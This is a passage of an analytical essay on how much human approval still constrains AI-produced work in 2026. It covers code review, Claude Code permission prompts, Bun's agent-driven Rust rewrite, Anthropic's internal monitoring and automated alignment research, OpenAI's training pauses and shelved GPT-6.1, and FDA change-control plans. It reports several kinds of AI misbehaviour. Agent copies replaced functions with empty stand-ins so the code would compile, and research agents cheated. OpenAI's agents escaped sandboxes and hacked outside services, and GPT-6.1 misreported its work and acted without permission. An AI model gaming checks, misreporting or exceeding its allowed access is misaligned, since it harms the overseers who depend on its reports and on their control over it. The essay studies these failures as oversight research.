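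Reviewers did not get faster. Among pull requests that a colleague commented on, the slowest tenth took more than about 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 hours before AI use took off. The company kept up by having colleagues comment on a smaller share of its changes, and late in the period it began letting an AI reviewer approve some changes by itself.

### Why a steady merge rate proves little

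The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues generously describe as "essentially flat". The unmerged share rose from 9% to 15% while the number of pull requests per developer doubled, so the number that failed to merge rose from about two a month per developer to nearly seven. Reviewers did not necessarily cause this increase, because authors also abandon their own pull requests and some of the latest ones may still have been waiting.

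Even a perfectly flat merge rate could have two opposite explanations at the company. Reviewers may be as strict as before and the code just as good. AI-labelled pull requests support this explanation, since they merge about as often as others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. But reviewers may also have become more lenient, or handed reviewing to software, so that worse changes now pass as easily as good ones used to. He and colleagues make this point themselves, writing that "the gate itself has changed" in such a case.

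What happened after merging is better evidence. If lax review had let in a lot of bad code, developers would have undone more changes, but the share of pull requests that reverse an earlier one fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. So quality probably did not drop suddenly. A slow decline is harder to rule out, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and fewer colleagues were reading the code. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain.

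The steady reversal rate is reassuring about the code, but it doesn't show that the human reviewers were useful. If the company dropped much of its human review and nothing visible got worse, then either the automated reviewers had taken over the useful part or the dropped reviews weren't catching much. Either way, someone who approved everything could have replaced the human reviewer on many changes without anyone noticing. On the one in five changes that still drew a written comment, a colleague may well have altered the code without rejecting it. Developers also normally direct the agent before a colleague sees the result, so they presumably discard some changes before review.

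Human review also seems to be thinning in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories (where projects store their code). It found no recorded review for 61% of them, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a trace, so 61% is an upper limit on the share accepted or rejected unread. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people with little stake in a project got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members did.

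*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source AI repositories. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and that rate held from early 2024 onwards. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low before agents wrote much code, so part of the difference comes from the kind of developer who becomes a fleet operator.

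Martin Monperrus, who writes about software engineering, argues that this is inevitable. He says a review works only if the reviewer and the producer go at a similar speed, so people must not check work that an AI produces. The company's record supports him on line-by-line reading but not on every kind of checking, because a person can also check something shorter than the code, such as a plan, a summary of test results or a decision to release.

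### More code than releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares how much code developers write with AI tools and how much reaches users. The study matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use and compared three generations of tools. Commits, the saved changes that make up pull requests, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line as the programmer types, by a cumulative 140% once interactive agents were added, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. But according to MIT Sloan, the same developers worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

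Something between writing code and releasing it still seems to hold back most of the extra work. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where 0 would mean that each kind of effort is useless without a fixed amount of the other, and values above 1 would mean that AI can largely stand in for people. For example, if both kinds of effort start with equal weight in the standard formula, multiplying AI effort by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and no amount of AI effort could raise it by more than 26% unless people did more too.

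But a developer may release little because she rejects bad versions or because she has no time to design, test and explain good ones. Replacing her with someone who always says yes would change what gets released only if finished versions were waiting for her decision. So the 30% is good evidence that people still limit how much software gets released, but weaker evidence that their judgment decides which software it is.

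Users are also a filter. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Even if a firm's owner merges and releases everything its agents write, the public may ignore most of it.

He and colleagues had no release records, so nobody can say whether their company's customers received twice as much. The company did make one decision about agents rather than code. It used a tool called Cursor early on, added Claude Code around the time of the mandate, and stopped using Cursor in February 2026. Pull request reviewers did not make that choice, which determined which agent wrote most of the company's code.

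### Approving one action at a time

An agent takes dozens of smaller steps to finish a change, such as editing a file or running a command. Claude Code's default settings used to ask the user to approve each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study Anthropic published in February 2026, used millions of interactions to examine how people handle this. Among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

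People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to the study text reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). Users who let the agent run without approving each step have more reason to interrupt, because they have to step in when it goes wrong.

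Anthropic calls this a steady accumulation of trust, but adds that some users may only now have changed a setting they never liked. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who were satisfied enough to keep using the agent. Whatever the explanation, an interruption comes after the agent has started, so it protects users only if they are watching and the damage is reversible.

Users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. The high approval rate for requests is unsurprising, since most commands are routine. The large gap between the two rates suggests that the same people will read and object when they get one item that describes what they care about instead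 of a hundred that don't. Some of the rejections are probably requests for a better plan.

Anthropic also tested human reviewers in the way suggested earlier for the retailer's approver. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check refused 89% of the same commands.

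These figures come from the company that sells the automated check, and the testers worked in a practice environment where a disaster would not have hurt them. People are probably more careful with their own projects. But indifference to a practice project doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions, which is the most important finding for delegation. It means an approver's review can go from a weak constraint to almost none in one afternoon, with no change in her authority or instructions.

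From 14 August, Anthropic made automated checking the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, unless users had set another default. The check allows actions it classes as safe and blocks the rest. If Anthropic's numbers are roughly right, approval of single actions became stricter when most users stopped giving it themselves. The change also moved approval from the owner to Anthropic, which now decides what counts as risky for everyone, although any user can switch back. The company reports that business users of the automatic mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Those go into the same review queue that the software company could not keep up with.

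### Sixty-four copies and one engineer

People can also delegate the starting of agents. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the language Zig, and it had recurring memory errors that another language, Rust, prevents automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that translating the 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. He reports doing it in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release Claude model, for about $165,000 at list prices. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product, though an unusually detailed one.

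Sumner ran about 50 "dynamic workflows", scripts that each start several copies of Claude, with each copy seeing only its own part of the job. Typically one copy wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. Claude wrote or edited many of the scripts at his request, so an agent was producing programs that launched more copies of itself. At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once. Nobody approved them one by one, and each ended with its task.

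There was very little selection among the agents. The copies shared the same weights and differed only in their instructions, and none was copied again because it had done well. The instructions did change over the 11 days, and Sumner chose the changes. About two minutes into the main run, the copies began to undo one another's work, and he had the workflow forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, some copies replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. The code could then compile without doing what it was meant to do, much like the objective hacking in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and a few hours later the copies had stopped using the stand-ins.

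He also made the large decisions. He chose to use Rust, to translate everything at once instead of in stages, and to keep the old structure so that his team would still recognise it. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, read through the resulting guide, and tried it on three files before he ran the workflows on all 1,448.

The workflows made nearly all the smaller decisions. They decided how to translate each function, how long each piece of data should stay in memory, and how to break circular dependencies between parts of the program. They divided up some 16,000 compiler errors and judged whether each repair was acceptable. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation at about two days, so most of the time went on making the result compile and pass its tests.

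Bun's existing test suite determined when the work was finished. It had more than a million checks and was written in a language that didn't depend on Zig, so the same tests could be run on the new version. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the rewrite once the whole suite passed on every platform, after confirming that the tests were really running and trying some commands himself.

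Sumner did not read all of the change, which added over a million lines and would take a year of full-time work to read at 500 lines an hour. He read a lot of it beside the original, and otherwise checked that the reviewing copies were catching real discrepancies. If a script had merged the code as soon as every test passed, Bun would very likely have ended up with the same code on about the same day. If someone who accepted everything had replaced Sumner from the start, the empty functions would probably have survived for much longer. His corrections to the process affected the result, but his approval at the end added little.

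The tests missed some of the small choices the workflows made. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, a copy of Claude had filled in a placeholder number and noted that a later phase would replace it, but none did. The placeholder reduced the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and large projects ran into this limit, which nobody had chosen and no test checked for.

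Sumner writes that he was confident enough in May to commit to the rewrite but not to release it, and in July the new version was still available only as a preview. However, Claude Code runs on Bun, and Anthropic had been shipping it with the Rust version since 17 June. In July, Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his own installation of Claude Code. The code around a model is part of an agent's configuration, so in this instance approving a code change also meant approving a change to an agent. Copies of Claude had written the new code, people at Anthropic accepted it, and it then spread to every user who updated. According to Sumner, Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise barely anyone noticed the change.

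## Release decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly use their current models to build the next ones, as well as the code around them. Before releasing a new model, a company has to make thousands of smaller decisions, such as which data to train on, which behaviour to reward and which of several fixes to keep. In 2026 both companies gave agents more of this work, while people still decided whether to release a model.

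### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In September it quantified that share with the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys the solution with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

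So even where Claude leads, somebody at Anthropic has decided that the task is worth doing and is supposed to be watching. The removal test requires knowing how often that person rejects Claude's work, and we can't infer that from how much Claude leads.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude did the rating, using internal records such as Slack messages. If Claude always overrates its own part by the same amount, that would inflate both the February and August figures and could not produce the rise between them. But a lot of the work may have been just below the AL4 threshold in February. If so, a modest improvement in Claude, or a change in how staff write about working with it, could have raised much of that work to AL4.

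An outside study gives the trend some support. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's staff. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, according to a summary by Globaia, though it would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 times or 3 times. It also found that AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

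Anthropic redacted a good deal of METR's report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing in part that the details would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

People at Anthropic see very little of what the agents do. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checked every action before it ran and blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second program read the records afterwards. Each week it flagged about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. People may read those 50 very carefully, and people decided what the monitors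 should look for, but nobody at Anthropic approves the agents' work step by step.

### Who chose which fix survived

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes one piece of delegated research closely enough to follow each choice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a job that alignment researchers do, which is to find a way of training a language model out of a particular kind of misbehaviour. They chose ten kinds, including sycophancy, deception, inventing claims and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The models under treatment were small ones whose weights are public. For each failure the process went like this:

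1. Five agents work in parallel. Each reads a survey of earlier research, a forum where the agents post their results and code, and a leaderboard, and then proposes a training method.
2. The agent describes the method in a short paper before it has any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads the code and refuses any method that uses test data or learns from a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the paper matches the code.
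3. The method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks for that failure. It disqualifies the method if the model has become clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.
5. The agents read the new results and start again, for up to 48 hours.

The agents can copy and extend one another's code, so the training methods form lineages much as the retailer's agents do. For each benchmark the program computes

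closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

which is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method has closed. It then takes the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closes half of the gap on each of two benchmarks gets 0.5. One that closes 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second gets only 0.3, although the ordinary average is the same, and a method that leaves any benchmark where it started gets zero. This makes it harder to win by doing well on a single test.

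No person chose between the methods. People chose the failures, the benchmarks, the forbidden shortcuts and the formula, and the agents could not edit any of these, whereas agents could edit the selection code in the *Hyperagents* appendix. Chen and colleagues also followed a rule in picking a method for the later tests, keeping whichever of the leading methods scored highest on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

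A program operated the approval step, and it is hard to say whether that step was binding. A check after the runs found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became the method that Chen and colleagues reported. But the agents knew that a monitor would read their code, and nobody knows how many would have used forbidden data if they had expected automatic approval.

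For all ten failures, the search's top method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers had covered, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

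In another experiment, 30 runs started from a human idea and 30 did not, and both kinds reached similar scores. An owner who cares only about the score loses little by leaving the direction to the agents. The two kinds of run may still have ended with different methods. Left to themselves, the agents mostly followed the published literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a well-known earlier paper.

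The methods became more complex over the course of a run for all ten failures, though no one had asked for this (Claude Sonnet 5 rated the complexity). More complex methods scored higher overall, but mainly because they came later. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the link weakened or reversed, so selection by score probably doesn't explain much of the growth. More likely, each agent adds to the code it inherits and seldom removes anything, which would put the change in the transmission term of Price's equation. Chen and colleagues required the short papers so that people could understand the methods, and growing complexity makes that harder.

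Good benchmarks already existed for the failures in this study. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that in research without them, even if no scheming agent sabotages the work, the results could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The company would then believe it had aligned its next model when it hadn't. This argument extends the reply from delegation to research.

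Chen and colleagues also tested something close to a company's model working on its successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full production training. The search used the same audit to choose the best solution, so 65% may be slightly too high.

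### Two pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI found only a week later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. Both views assume that agents obey their owners, but these agents did not.

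OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume once it was safe. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

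As part of that monitoring, people decide whether to stop an activity. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The retailer's head of customer service, by contrast, usually approves when in doubt.

On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. The monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That was much faster than in July but much slower than the half-hour in the August rule, if the rule covered this alarm.

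OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During the halt, it had teams of agents attack its own research systems. Some agents escaped from their sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. People decided when to resume, but agents had produced much of the evidence they used.

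Both pauses show that owners do sometimes stop training. But a pause alone does not change which lineages persist, because it delays all of them by about the same amount. Changes the company makes during the pause can. OpenAI says it strengthened its alignment training and raised the thresholds a model must meet, and those changes could affect every later version.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

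OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in early September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, but worse than GPT-6 in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with work without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

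*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Jain said that a model that gives up at every obstacle is useless, but training it to persist can also teach it to push past limits. GPT-6.1 had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness.

OpenAI's approval step decided whether GPT-6.1 was released, since an approver who accepted everything would have released it in October. OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering version of GPT-4o only after people had used it, but it rejected GPT-6.1 before release, based on tests. The phrase "didn't quite" suggests a near miss, so it probably mattered how high the standard was, as well as that there was one.

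Both views assume that agents are obedient, and the reasons for the refusal also bear on that assumption. At OpenAI, obedience varies between versions, and the release decision is one of the things that selects for it. If the company stopped refusing to release versions like GPT-6.1, disobedient agents would reach customers, and the first premise of the owner-selection view would no longer hold.

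How well a release decision selects for obedience depends on the tests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets that it was not supposed to touch. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Later in September, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (which tamper with software that other people install) in simulations. Both results can be right, because the tests put the models in different situations, but an approver who saw only OpenAI's results would have formed a quite different idea of Astra from one who saw only the institute's.

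### Whether a shelved model's lineage ends

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after announcing that it would not release GPT-6.1. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), a Bloomberg story, covers the launch but does not say how the two models are related.

The answer depends on the base model, the network produced by the long first stage of training on text. Shorter stages then teach it to act as an assistant, and a company can run these many times from the same base model. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 47 days before the launch. Judging by these dates, GPT-6.2 very likely started from a base model that OpenAI already had, because training a new one usually takes months. It may have been the one used for GPT-6.1, but OpenAI could have had another ready.

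If GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 share a base, OpenAI may have discarded GPT-6.1's later training, gone back to an earlier saved version and trained again. That would have ended GPT-6.1's branch, but the base and everything it had learned would have continued in GPT-6.2. Or OpenAI may have kept training GPT-6.1 until it passed, in which case the lineage never ended and the refusal in effect required more training. If GPT-6.2 had a different base, GPT-6.1's weights would have no descendants, but the data, reward signals and methods that produced them could still have gone into the next model. As Drexler's argument about components suggests, the recipe for a model may be reused even if its weights are not.

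The recipe matters most if GPT-6.1's faults came from how OpenAI rewarded persistence, because the same rewards would tend to produce the same faults in a new set of weights. Further training of GPT-6.1 carries a different risk. Once a company trains a model against a test the model failed, the test becomes part of the proxy score. A model trained this way to correct dishonesty may learn to report its actions honestly only in situations that resemble the test. The usual protection is to judge the result by tests not used in the training, as Chen and colleagues did with their unseen benchmark.

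*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that GPT-6.1 already existed in early September and that OpenAI could do most of its training within a week. It argues that pauses in training won't mean very much if a generation takes that little time. The same holds for refusing to release a single version. A company that can make another candidate in a few weeks can more easily be strict about each one, but each refusal also has less effect because a similar model will soon be ready.

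GPT-6.2 beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on a benchmark of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It is OpenAI's first public model to reach the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement, meaning it can speed up the development of new AI. Seven weeks after the approval step kept one version from the public, OpenAI released a version better suited to helping build its own successors.

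### What it costs an owner to refuse

OpenAI chose to accept the disadvantages of these refusals. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a reason to doubt that owners can keep doing so, in a story about what he called the "production web". In it, companies adopt software that assists their managers, and later software that replaces them. The firms that automate most fully are faster and cheaper, so they grow at the expense of firms that keep people in charge. Eventually they trade mainly with one another, and what they produce depends less and less on what people need. By the time people realise this, they rely on the automated firms for necessities and can't shut them down.

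Critch called the process "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't depend on any particular company or AI system. If one firm refused to automate, others would take its business. So an approval step can be binding inside a company and still make little difference to which agents the industry runs.

How quickly a company loses market share by refusing a trait depends on how much the refusal reduces its sales. Suppose two companies start with half the market each, and one refuses a trait that the other accepts. If the refusing company's sales fall by 5% each quarter relative to its rival's, it will still have 40% of the market after two years and 26% after five. Competition would take a long time to drive it out of the market, but its managers can calculate these losses in advance and may accept the trait within the first year.

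Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped the promise in February 2026 when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could be less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

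Anthropic's reasoning is partly non-commercial. If only the careful companies stop, the careless ones decide what the next models are like, so a lone refusal may achieve nothing except the loss of a careful competitor. But every company in a close race can reason this way about the others. A promise to pause only with a clear lead also no longer applies when the race is closest, which is when a company is under the most pressure to skip a check.

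One remedy is for companies to slow down together, because a company that refuses something loses no customers to rivals that refuse it too. In the two-company example, the 5% falls to zero. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, according to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*. Amodei said his plan would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI.

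The supporters disagreed on how to do it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted them to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. A joint slowdown also requires each company to be able to check that the others are complying. Anthropic's index and its plan to admit outside evaluators would help with that. METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace, but the data ended in late October and mostly covered the year before the essay, so they don't show whether the company slowed afterwards.

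A defender of the owner-selection view can argue that competition still leaves owners a choice, because OpenAI held back without waiting for anyone else. It paused training in the summer, when both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and a delay could put their releases on different timetables, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted. It also gave up GPT-6.1 the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often shown new products.

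That is a good answer to the claim that owners can't refuse, but a weaker one to Critch, whose argument is about refusals that have to last. The two announced halts in training lasted 14 and 11 days, and the public waited seven weeks for a replacement for GPT-6.1. Investors had apparently not abandoned OpenAI, which was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though nobody knows what the valuation would have been without the delays. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 just days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. No company has yet held back something for a year or more while its customers wanted it and its rivals sold it.

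When agents do the inner work, a company loses less by refusing a single candidate, because the agents can soon produce another, but it loses more progress by stopping work altogether. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, a two-week pause there now gives up about as much progress as a four-week pause would have a year earlier.

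## Approving a range of changes in advance: medical devices and the EU AI Act

OpenAI set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, and its own staff judged the result. A company that sells software for reading medical scans in the United States must also satisfy an outside regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA used to require a new application for every significant change. That rule suits a hip implant better than software, which its maker can retrain whenever new scans arrive. The FDA can now approve a range of changes once, and the maker then picks new versions within that range. An owner who lets a script search for new versions of an agent is, in effect, also approving a range of changes, but usually without writing the range down.

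### The FDA's change plans

Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. According to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, 96% by this route. After clearance, the maker must notify the FDA again before it makes a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

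In December 2022 Congress created an exception, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, and if the FDA clears the plan, the maker can make changes consistent with it without a new notification. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, the FDA may clear such a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the changes and would remain substantially equivalent to the predicate, the existing device it was compared with.

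The latest guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and asks for three things:

- A description of the planned modifications. These should be specific, limited and verifiable, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The maker states whether the device will change automatically or by hand, whether all copies will change together, and how often.
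- A protocol for developing, testing and introducing each modification, including the criteria that a new version must meet.
- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the modifications and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

A change that is not in the plan, or that fails the plan's tests, needs a new submission. Earlier draft guidance for all devices generally excluded changes that need new clinical data or extend the device to new groups of patients, according to Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan also does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

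Few makers have a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a research letter that found one for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The second study seems to have used a narrower set of devices, since the FDA has lately authorised about 280 a year. By either count, most makers still submit significant changes one at a time or avoid making them.

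### One device and its first update

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, reads chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a lung-scarring disease that doctors find hard to tell apart from some 200 related ones. It returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". The FDA authorised it in 2024 after a test on 300 patients. Among the 137 with suitably detailed scans, it detected 55% of those who had the disease and correctly did not flag 82% of those who didn't. For a panel of experts, the figures were 20% and 95%.

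In *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, FDA reviewers objected that the maker's choice of comparisons favoured the device. They also worried that the scans, taken between 2005 and 2018, might not represent modern equipment. They saw only "a small probable benefit" and required a further study after the device went on sale.

Imvaria applied to add a change plan on 30 June 2025, and the FDA cleared it on 7 November, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*. The retailer's script would have produced 18 weekly winners in that time, which is a practical argument for approving ranges instead of versions. Imvaria's plan permits a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as age, sex and lung function. For each change, the company must show that performance is no worse, using the same statistical standards as in the original clearance. Imvaria may therefore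 replace almost everything in the configuration, as long as the device does the same job about as accurately.

The company must still approve changes itself. In its clearance letter, the FDA (2025) reminds Imvaria that quality rules require it to review, approve and document design changes whether or not the regulator needs to see them.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. Version 2 keeps version 1 and adds a second model that reads the scan together with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out after a deep breath). It combines the new model's output with version 1's, or uses version 1 alone if any of the extra information is missing.

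The researchers, who include Imvaria's chief executive, tested both versions on the 300 patients that the FDA had considered. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease and raised 26 false alarms, while version 1 detected 34 and raised 29. The versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the improvement was not statistically significant. An approver who accepted everything would also have approved version 2, and the paper doesn't report any candidates that failed, so this one successful update can't show whether the plan restricts which updates are released.

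How far performance can fall over several updates depends on which earlier version each new one is compared with. One of the plan's tests required version 2 to be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1, after allowing for chance. A version that detected four fewer patients than its predecessor would probably have passed. If that were the only test, and each version were compared only with the one before, five such updates could reduce the number of patients detected from 34 to 14.

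But the plan also sets fixed targets of detecting more than 30% of patients with the disease and avoiding a false alarm in more than 80% of the others. If Imvaria applies the usual 5% significance test to all 300 patients, a new version must detect at least 33 of the 83 patients with the disease, only one fewer than version 1. The fixed targets thus play the same role for Fibresolve as January's saved copy does for the retailer. Congress added a similar safeguard in the statute, published on govinfo, which allows only the version that the FDA cleared before any planned changes to serve as the predicate for another device.

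The plan is a weaker safeguard when a search tries many versions. Suppose a script tested a hundred versions of Fibresolve on these 300 patients, none of them truly better than version 1. If their results varied independently, and by as much as the uncertainty in the published comparison, the best would appear to detect six or seven percentage points more of the patients. That is nearly twice the gain that Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues reported. Nothing suggests that Imvaria did this. But a plan written for an occasional update would need fresh test patients, or a limit on the number of attempts, to control an automated search.

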